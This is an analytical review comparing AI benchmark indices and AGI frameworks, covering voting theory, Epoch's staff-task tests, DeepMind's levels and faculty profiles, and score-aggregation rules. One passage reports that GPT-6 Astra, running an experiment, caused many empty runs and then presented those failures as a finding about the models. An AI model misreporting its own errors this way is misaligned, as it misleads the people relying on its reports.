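*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index in November with a score of 65. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, but the score doesn't account for time or cost. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first that month on a different benchmark, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover eleven domains, including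 chip design, law and biology, and deliberately exclude fields such as government and real estate. Both rankings can be accurate because they combine different abilities.

### Benchmarks as voters

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) apply results from voting theory to rankings based on many tests, treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. They distinguish ordinal systems, which use only the order of the models on each test, from cardinal systems, which use the scores.

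Ordinal systems avoid the problem of incomparable units, but they are subject to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It applies when there are at least three models and a finite number of tests, and the tests may rank the models in any order. Arrow required a rule to always produce a complete, consistent ranking, to rank one model above another if every test does, and to order any two models based only on how the tests order those two. He proved that the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which a single test decides every comparison regardless of the others.

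Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one test ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tests.

Average rank, which many leaderboards use, always gives a consistent order, but adding a third model can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a developer releases model C, which comes last on the three tests that A wins and second on the other two, behind B and ahead of A. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, even though neither model's results have changed and C is worse than B on every test.

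*Intelligence via ultrafilters* also treats environments as voters. It can avoid dictatorship, where a single environment decides every comparison, only because it has infinitely many voters. With a finite list of tests, its definition of a majority would always let one test decide the whole ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to a cardinal system such as the Artificial Analysis index, because it uses the sizes of the differences between scores. Adding C to an average of fixed scores therefore doesn't affect A and B. But a cardinal system needs comparable units across tests.

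Zhang and Hardt studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily changes that should be irrelevant altered the overall ranking. Tests that agree give a stable ranking, but they may agree because they measure much the same thing. A high general factor therefore suggests that an index's ranking is stable, but also that the index may be narrow. An index that added protein folding, musical pitch and physical dexterity would describe more of what machines can do, but its ranking would depend more heavily on the rule for combining results.

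### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch has also tested the top models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, graded against the standards for employees. The score is the share of grading criteria met, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October.

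Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A mistake like that can make a report useless even if it meets most of its criteria.

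GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them alongside four other models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

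Claudiness may explain part of the gap, since Epoch's tasks have more in common with office work than with advanced mathematics. It can't explain all of it, because the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also differed in mathematics and software engineering but tied at 65%. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and another employer might find a different gap.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, partly because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably and that Epoch now partly automates. On the remaining tasks, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points apart in the average share of criteria met, but both score zero when ranked by the number of tasks on which they met the employee standard.

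## Google DeepMind's frameworks, which report breadth and performance separately

Indices like Epoch's combine how well and how widely a system performs into one number. Researchers at Google DeepMind report the two separately, first in a 2023 table of levels and then in a method for drawing up cognitive profiles, published in March 2026.

### The 2023 table

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper usually called *Levels of AGI*, places each AI system in a table with rows for performance and columns for generality. Performance is how the system compares with people on a task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches the required level. Above the first level, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

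| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
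| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues made these placements in 2023, when they put language models at level 2 for writing short essays and simple code, but at level 1 for most tasks, including mathematics. That judgement is now out of date, as AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test.

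AlphaFold is a level 5 narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 is a level 1 general one, but levels can be compared directly only within the same column. Across columns, one cell dominates another, and so clearly outranks it, only if it is at least as high on both performance and generality. This rule orders 35 of the 45 pairs that the ten cells form. Each of the other ten pairs has a narrow system at a higher level than a general one, and AlphaFold and ChatGPT are the most extreme case. Ranking those two would require a rule for weighing performance against generality, and Morris and colleagues don't offer one.

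A system can appear in both columns. The language models of 2023 are also in the narrow column, rated Competent for essays and simple code. The narrow column works much like the best-domain rule because it rates a system on what it does best.

### How many tasks "most" means

A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves over "most" cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them and may be far better on some. This is a count threshold, but the required number of tasks is unspecified.

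Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They write that a system passing the majority of a future AGI benchmark could count as general for practical purposes. In the same passage, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, and they mention 90% only as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. They also write that anyone can show a system falls short of AGI at a given level by finding things that most people manage and it doesn't. By that test, a system must handle ordinary tasks in every domain.

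The uneven frontier model, with six scores of 200, two of 100, one of 50 and one of 10, gets a different result under each version. If a majority of the ten domains is enough, its level depends on its sixth-highest score, which is 200, or twice the human reference. If 90% of the domains are required, its level depends on its ninth-highest score, which is 50. If the domain where it scores 10 is something most people can do, the last version rules it out.

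They don't require 100% because individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. But the table already sets a standard that no individual can meet. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting. That makes sense for one job at a time, but nobody matches the median lawyer, programmer, translator and accountant all at once. If the list of tasks covers many professions, even a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any person alive.

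Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be mandatory. Their candidates are the metacognitive tasks of learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, which depends on judging one's own chances of being right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, but lists calibration and learning efficiency among the remaining human advantages, along with reliability on long projects and genuine novelty. The best models of 2026 could well qualify as Competent or higher if learning and calibration count as a few tasks among hundreds, but could fail if they are mandatory.

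### Generality by degrees

The table has five levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. Apart from a zero for systems that can do nothing, their scale has five steps:

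- G.1: one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones.
- G.2: a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that draw on different abilities.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all of them.

AlphaGo gets G.1, a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3. The original AlphaFold would presumably also get G.1. The scale separates a self-driving car from a Go program, which the 2023 table can't do, but G.3 is a broad level that covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them.

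A graded scale also needs a standard of performance, because a system's breadth depends on how well it must do a task for the task to count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's standard changes as the scale goes up. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, but G.3, as described, requires only that the system "operate successfully" across domains. ChatGPT-3.5 had mastered very little by the standard AlphaGo set in Go. Reporting the number of domains passed at each of the five performance levels would avoid the problem, but every system would then have five numbers.

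Their profiles score each system on generality, autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), without combining the four scores. The Waymo car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four, so it ranks above it. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 can't be ranked this way, because AlphaGo is more autonomous and ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on the other three.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes further by scoring generality from 0 to 1. Half of the score comes from the average across cognitive domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning), and the other half comes from a single sensorimotor score. A system that reasons perfectly but has no body therefore gets 0.5, the same as a robot that moves perfectly but can't reason at all. Morris and colleagues instead count physical skill as a bonus that AGI doesn't require. AlphaFold scores close to zero either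 way, but including sensorimotor skill can lower a chatbot's score by up to 0.5.

### Ten faculties and no total

The 2026 framework replaces the two columns with ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat eight of them as building blocks and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, as composites that draw on the rest. They want several tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks should be held out, meaning unpublished, so that the answers can't be in a model's training data. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

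Each system gets a percentile for each faculty, relative to the sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues don't combine these percentiles into a single score, whereas a rival list of ten abilities comes with a total out of 100. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for reporting results separately. If providers report performance by task category, each organisation can weight the categories to suit its own work.

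Testers still combine scores within each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes remembering facts, particular events, skills and planned actions, as well as discarding outdated information. A model that stores an enormous number of facts but keeps no record of last week's conversations could score above the median on memory if the tester averages the tests. Burnell and colleagues mention averaging as the simplest approach and suggest that a statistical model of the underlying ability might be more robust. Neither method would show the gap unless the tester also reported results within the faculty.

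They illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the sample median in at least one faculty, and they expect it to struggle in at least some real-world situations. The second is above the median in all ten faculties. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it matches almost anyone in the sample at anything, although they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Their drawing of the third profile sets a stricter standard, because it shows the system beating the best score in the sample on every faculty. They prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

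### How many people are above the median on everything

The second profile sounds like an ordinary person, but few people have it. Suppose that people's scores in the ten faculties follow a joint normal distribution, that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, and that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The median is then 0 too. Now take eleven independent standard normal variables, Z₀ to Z₁₀, and write each ability as a difference:

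Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀) / √2, for i = 1 to 10

The difference between two independent standard normal variables has a variance of 2, so dividing it by √2 brings the variance back to 1. Any two abilities share only Z₀, so their correlation is 0.5. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a joint normal distribution, so these ten scaled differences have the same joint distribution as the ten faculties.

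A person is above the median in faculty i when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀. She is above it in all ten only when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven variables. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, or about 9%.

The same reasoning gives the share of people who pass a rule requiring above-median performance in any given number of faculties. The number of faculties in which someone is above the median depends only on where Z₀ ranks among the eleven, and all eleven ranks are equally likely. So 1/11 of people are above the median in no faculty, 1/11 in exactly one, and so on up to ten. If the rule requires at least nine faculties, 18% of people pass, and if it requires at least eight, 27% do. More than half pass only if it requires five or fewer.

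The share of people above the median in every faculty depends heavily on how correlated the faculties are. It is 0.1% if they are unrelated, about 4% at a correlation of 0.3, 17% at 0.7, and 50% only if they are perfectly correlated. If the general factor found in people explained its usual 40% to 50% of the variance in every faculty, and nothing else linked the faculties, the correlations would be 0.4 to 0.5, and 6% to 9% of people would pass. Some of those would still fail because of measurement error.

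Burnell and colleagues describe the second system as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But if a system were exactly at the median in all ten faculties, only 1/11 of people would score below it in all ten, and another 1/11 would score above it in all ten. The remaining 82% would be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others. On the same assumptions, only about one adult in 100,000 matches the third profile, which is at or above the 99th percentile in all ten.

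So a system that scores just above the median in every faculty is mediocre in each, but its abilities are more even than most people's, which makes "typical of humans" the wrong description. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. That is reasonable if human intelligence means what the whole population can do, but roughly ten adults in eleven would also fail this test.

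How far a system falls short matters more than whether it does. The smallest of ten independent standard normal variables averages −1.54, and dividing by √2 gives −1.09, so an average person's weakest faculty is about 1.09 standard deviations below the mean, near the 14th percentile. An AI system whose worst faculty is at that level is like an ordinary adult in this respect, but one that can't retain anything new from one day to the next is well outside the normal human range. A rule describing a typical adult could require an average at the median and at least about the 14th percentile in each faculty. Rotterdam's rule for first-year students has the same form.

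### Measuring how jagged a profile is

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, accept that people's abilities are jagged too, so they compare a model with the average of a group of people. For each task, they subtract the human mean from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They then clip the results, for example to between −3 and 3, so that one superhuman score can't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these clipped scores. It is zero for a model that is above the human mean by the same number of standard deviations on every task, or below it by the same number on every task.

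Their worked example uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the mean, so the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while the index fell to 0.91. However, the two tasks compare the models with different kinds of people, since Morris and colleagues treat the competition entrants as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score might well reach the cap of 3, and its index would then be 2.01.

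The index describes the shape of a profile and can't be used to rank systems. A specialist that scores +3 in one domain and −3 in nine gets an index of 1.8, while a system that scores +3 in five and −3 in five gets the maximum of 3, even though it is far more useful. Two models with the same index can also be dangerous in different ways. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is skilled at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safeguards.

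They also redescribe the levels of AGI as a "floor" of general capability, with a system's strengths as spikes above it. Taken literally, this is the weakest-domain rule, which is much stricter than the 2023 requirement of a minimum over "most" tasks. The uneven model's floor would then be 10.

Other researchers have since published profiles, though not on the ten faculties. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on their 18 capabilities and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that competing models have broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. They leave human profiles on the same scales to later work. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which does include people, reports that the gap between the highest and lowest cognitive function scores averages 9.44 points for human groups and 45.27 for language models. The leading models are weakest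 in metacognition and self-awareness. The human figure comes from group averages, which hide differences between individuals, so it makes people look more uniform than they are.

Visual puzzles, the low point of the Gemini example, are no longer a reliable weakness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a newer, interactive version of these puzzles. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between steps. A profile therefore has to specify the setup as well as the model.

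AI models still get some very easy questions wrong. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) explains that it tests whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that it has 544 prompts covering 20 basic capabilities, such as counting objects and reading signs, and that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Morris and colleagues had raised a similar concern about reliability in 2023, when they rejected the claim that language models were already AGI. They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough.

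A full profile needs tests that mostly didn't exist when the framework came out. In their launch announcement, Burnell and colleagues named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations. Six months later, AGI Society found that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had never been tested directly on GPT-6 Astra. Until these gaps are filled, testers can show that a model fails the all-median profile on a faculty they measure well, but they can't show that it passes.

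## GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored on ten human abilities under different rules

In October 2025, 33 researchers published *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI systems on ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence and adds the scores into a total, with each ability worth 10%. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and a total of 100% means AGI. It leaves out economic value because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

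### The theory behind the ten abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, draws on more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests. It arranges abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

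*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities compiled by Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 authors. It notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that because psychologists drew up the list of abilities for people and fixed it in advance, no developer can pass by excelling at a favourable part of it. But the tests and weights don't have the same independence, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for AI. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests strongly predict results on other tests, but that may not hold for AI.

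Human tests can also stop measuring what they were designed to measure when a machine takes them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and again by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. A measure of sexism is very different from a test of memory, so this is only a weak reason to doubt the ten scores, but a better reason to check what they predict.

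### How a system earns its points

Each ability is worth up to ten points, and the table gives the revised scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
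| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's first published total was 58, which included 5 points for working memory, but the sub-scores for that ability add up to only 4. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so the rule for combining the scores affects how far each model seems to be from AGI but not which one ranks higher.

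Induction, for example, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. They have two private sets of these puzzles, each with a drawn version and a version in words. For each version, they average the system's percentiles on the two sets, relative to a human population. The system earns no points for an average below the 50th percentile, one point for an average from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points for an average at the 90th or above. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

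The total is an average, but several of the sub-scores follow other rules. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, which is a count threshold. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must have every listed skill, including mental rotation and reading charts. For visual perception, a system gets two points for mastering one of five tasks and four points only for mastering all five, so mastering four tasks earns the same score as mastering one. GPT-5 got two points for visual perception.

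The hardest mathematics questions come from school competitions and undergraduate courses, and GPT-5 already has all ten points for them. Because scores are capped, GPT-6 Astra could not score higher in mathematics, even though it has nearly mastered FrontierMath. AlphaFold would presumably score zero on all ten abilities, since even the biology test is a school exam.

A total of 100% is also harder to reach than its name suggests. Nine in ten people would lose points on the matrices alone, because full marks require a score at the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this by describing 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, rather than that of someone with a college degree.

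### Amnesia at 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports a rule closer to the weakest-domain rule than to the sum they use. The choice of rule doesn't affect which systems pass, because when ability scores are capped, every average reaches 100% only when every ability does.

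They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a language model that can't store new memories but has a very large working memory can reread an entire project each time it answers. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks, and that the second doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

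The memory tests are designed to rule out such workarounds. Testers switch off external tools and ask questions in a new session, often after the system has had the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. In one test, the system must recall a phone number from the earlier session, and in another, the plot of a 3,000-word story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests.

A customer may not care whether an assistant remembers a project or rereads it, as long as the work is good. The distinction matters more for forecasting, because rereading may be enough for a week of work but fail for a year of it. Better engineering may delay that failure without any change to the model's own memory.

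### The same profile under stricter averages

Fourati keeps the ten scores but, instead of adding them, averages their power means from p = −1 to p = 1. The result is an area score because it comes from the area under the curve of those means. He argues that abilities depend on one another, so severe weakness in one limits the rest. His figures and the recalculations that follow start from GPT-5's first total of 58.

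| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Area score | 7 | 24 |

He bases part of his case on the positive manifold, the tendency of people who score well on one ability test to score well on others. This pattern in humans doesn't show what a system can do when it is strong in some abilities and weak in others. He argues more directly that a missing ability can cripple work that depends on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree.

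GPT-5's area score of 24 comes mostly from the half of the curve between p = 0 and p = 1, where the average height is about 46. Between p = −1 and p = 0 the average is just over 1, because the zero for memory pulls the combined score down. The area score is therefore roughly half of GPT-5's average under the more lenient exponents.

### A floor of one millionth

In these calculations, Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number, or floor. Read literally, his formula sets the floor at a millionth of a point on the 100-point scale, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10. The published 16 uses the floor in his appendix, which is a millionth of the human level, or a ten-thousandth of a point.

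The table shows how GPT-5's results depend on the number entered for memory storage, with 100 as the human level and everything else unchanged.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (published floor) | 58.0 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 24 |
| 1 (floor of 1%) | 58.1 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 36 |
| 10 (one memory test passed) | 59.0 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 49 |
| 30 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 55 |

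Raising the floor to 1% more than doubles the geometric mean, although the model is no better at anything. Real progress from 1% to 30% then adds only another 16 points. The smallest nonzero score possible on these memory tests is one point out of ten, or 10% of the human level, which is 100,000 times the published floor. A zero means that GPT-5 failed every memory test, but it can't be used to determine whether the model has a millionth of a person's memory or a twentieth.

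Fourati tries raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30, as a guess at what a "GPT-6" might do, and reports that the overall scores rise substantially. The change adds three points to the average and lifts the geometric mean to about 55. If GPT-5 gained the same three points by perfecting its reasoning instead, its average would also be 61, but its geometric mean would be only 16.3. A developer trying to raise the geometric mean would therefore improve memory first, as Fourati intends. But most of the gain would come from the first memory test the model passed, which could be as simple as repeating a few short passages two days later.

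The choice of floor can change which of two systems ranks higher. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory. With the published floor, this system scores 38 on area, while a GPT-5 that has passed one memory test scores 49, even though the system without memory is at least as good at everything else and far better at most of it. With a floor of 1%, the system without memory scores 56 and the improved GPT-5 still scores 49.

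Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every sub-score counts equally, and its speed score falls from 30 to 0.01. He concludes that 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. Yet the speed score comes from ten tests worth one point each, of which GPT-5 passed three, and the geometric mean would be 0.01 whether it missed the other seven narrowly or badly. A different floor also raises the area above 24, so 24 isn't an upper bound.

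### One memory or two

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability among McGrew's 16. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as two abilities. Their notes match each to its own broad ability in the theory, so the split also has support in psychology.

If the two memory abilities were counted as one, GPT-5 would score 20 on it, the average of 0 and 40, and its profile would contain no zero. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine abilities would be 62 and its geometric mean 55, with no floor needed. The fall from 58 to 16 therefore depends on counting the two memory abilities separately.

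The list's compilers were sorting human abilities, but how they divided them also determined much of GPT-5's geometric mean, which they didn't intend. That doesn't make the merged list better, because a single score of 20 for "memory" would hide the serious defect that a model retains nothing from yesterday.

### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati's second test contains no zeros, so it avoids the floor. He uses 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The benchmarks include science questions, coding, visual puzzles and long-text comprehension. Gemini 3 Pro comes first at every exponent, with an area score of 67. It also has the best result on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, so almost any reasonable rule would rank it first.

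The choice of rule decides whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks higher. GPT-5.1 leads on the arithmetic mean by 58.2 to 56.5, while Claude leads on the geometric mean by 42.3 to 39.7. The reversal is due to one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scores 3.5 on it and Claude scores 36.2. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 also leads on the geometric mean, by about 46 to 43.

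Someone who wants an agent to operate office software has good reason to care about that result. The influence of MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, is harder to defend. GPT-5.1 scores 1.0 on it and Claude 1.6. Both fail almost completely, but the geometric mean depends on ratios, so the 0.6-point gap counts as much as a gap between 50 and 80 on another test.

None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. The second test therefore omits the weakness that most affected the first, and Gemini 3 Pro's 67 can't be compared with GPT-5's 24. If Fourati had added an eighteenth benchmark for long-term memory and Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero, its geometric mean would have dropped from 67 to 32. Fourati writes that an aggregate covers only what its benchmarks test, and that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability can't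 be described as having achieved some fraction of AGI. That is sensible, but it also means that GPT-5's score of 24% can't be described as 24% of AGI.

### The appeal to ARC-AGI-2

To show that 24 is more realistic than 58, Fourati compares it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised solutions don't help. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. For GPT-4 he uses a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which it scored roughly 6%, compared with its area score of 7.

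Results from two models on two different tests are very little evidence, particularly because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made it. An easier set of puzzles might have given a score close to 58. The two scores also don't match in Fourati's second test, where Gemini 3 Pro has an area score of 67 but scores 31 on ARC-AGI-2.

Later models have undermined the comparison further. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026. If the puzzles tracked the area score, GPT-5.5's area score would be about 85. But with the published floor, a system that scores zero on any of the ten abilities can't get an area score above 38, even with perfect marks on the other nine. To reach 85, GPT-5.5 would have had to acquire a long-term memory and most of the other missing abilities within a few months. It is much more likely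 that the two measures had matched by luck, since the puzzles don't test long-term memory.

### Newer models

The scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a full scoring of a 2026 model on the ten abilities. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still took its scores for a frontier model from their table. *GIM* (2026) profiles more recent models using seven categories of its own, and finds that some with similar overall scores have different strengths. Todd predicted that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 when running inside agent software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

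GPT-5 lost three points for reasoning, two on the matrices and one for adapting when the rules of a card-sorting game change without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the matrices to the ARC-AGI puzzles and the card game to their interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra does very well. Astra might therefore earn all three points, though good results on a related test don't guarantee it.

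The memory score is harder to guess because it depends on what counts as part of the system, as Astra's score did on ARC-AGI-3. The rules for the memory tests clearly exclude internet search. A file of notes that an assistant saves and rereads is less clear-cut, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for real memory. For a model with GPT-5's other scores, allowing the notes might add one to ten points to the total. Passing even one memory test with their help would raise its geometric mean from 16 to 50.

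## What specialist and general systems have achieved in use

AlphaFold would presumably score zero on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, yet millions of people have used its predictions and two of its makers won a Nobel Prize for it. General models have gone from doing school mathematics poorly to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than a century.

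### AlphaFold's record

AlphaFold's best-known test is CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures held every two years. The organisers use structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 round, CASP14, which had 146 entries. The next best method's was 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

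AlphaFold also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended. This test was harder in one respect because it scored whole chains, while the CASP figure comes from scoring the compact parts of a protein separately.

In 2021, laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. Google DeepMind and the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI now offer more than 260 million predicted structures for free in their *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of the human body's protein material with a known or predicted structure rose from 48% to 76% with AlphaFold's predictions included. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.5 million users of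 the website.

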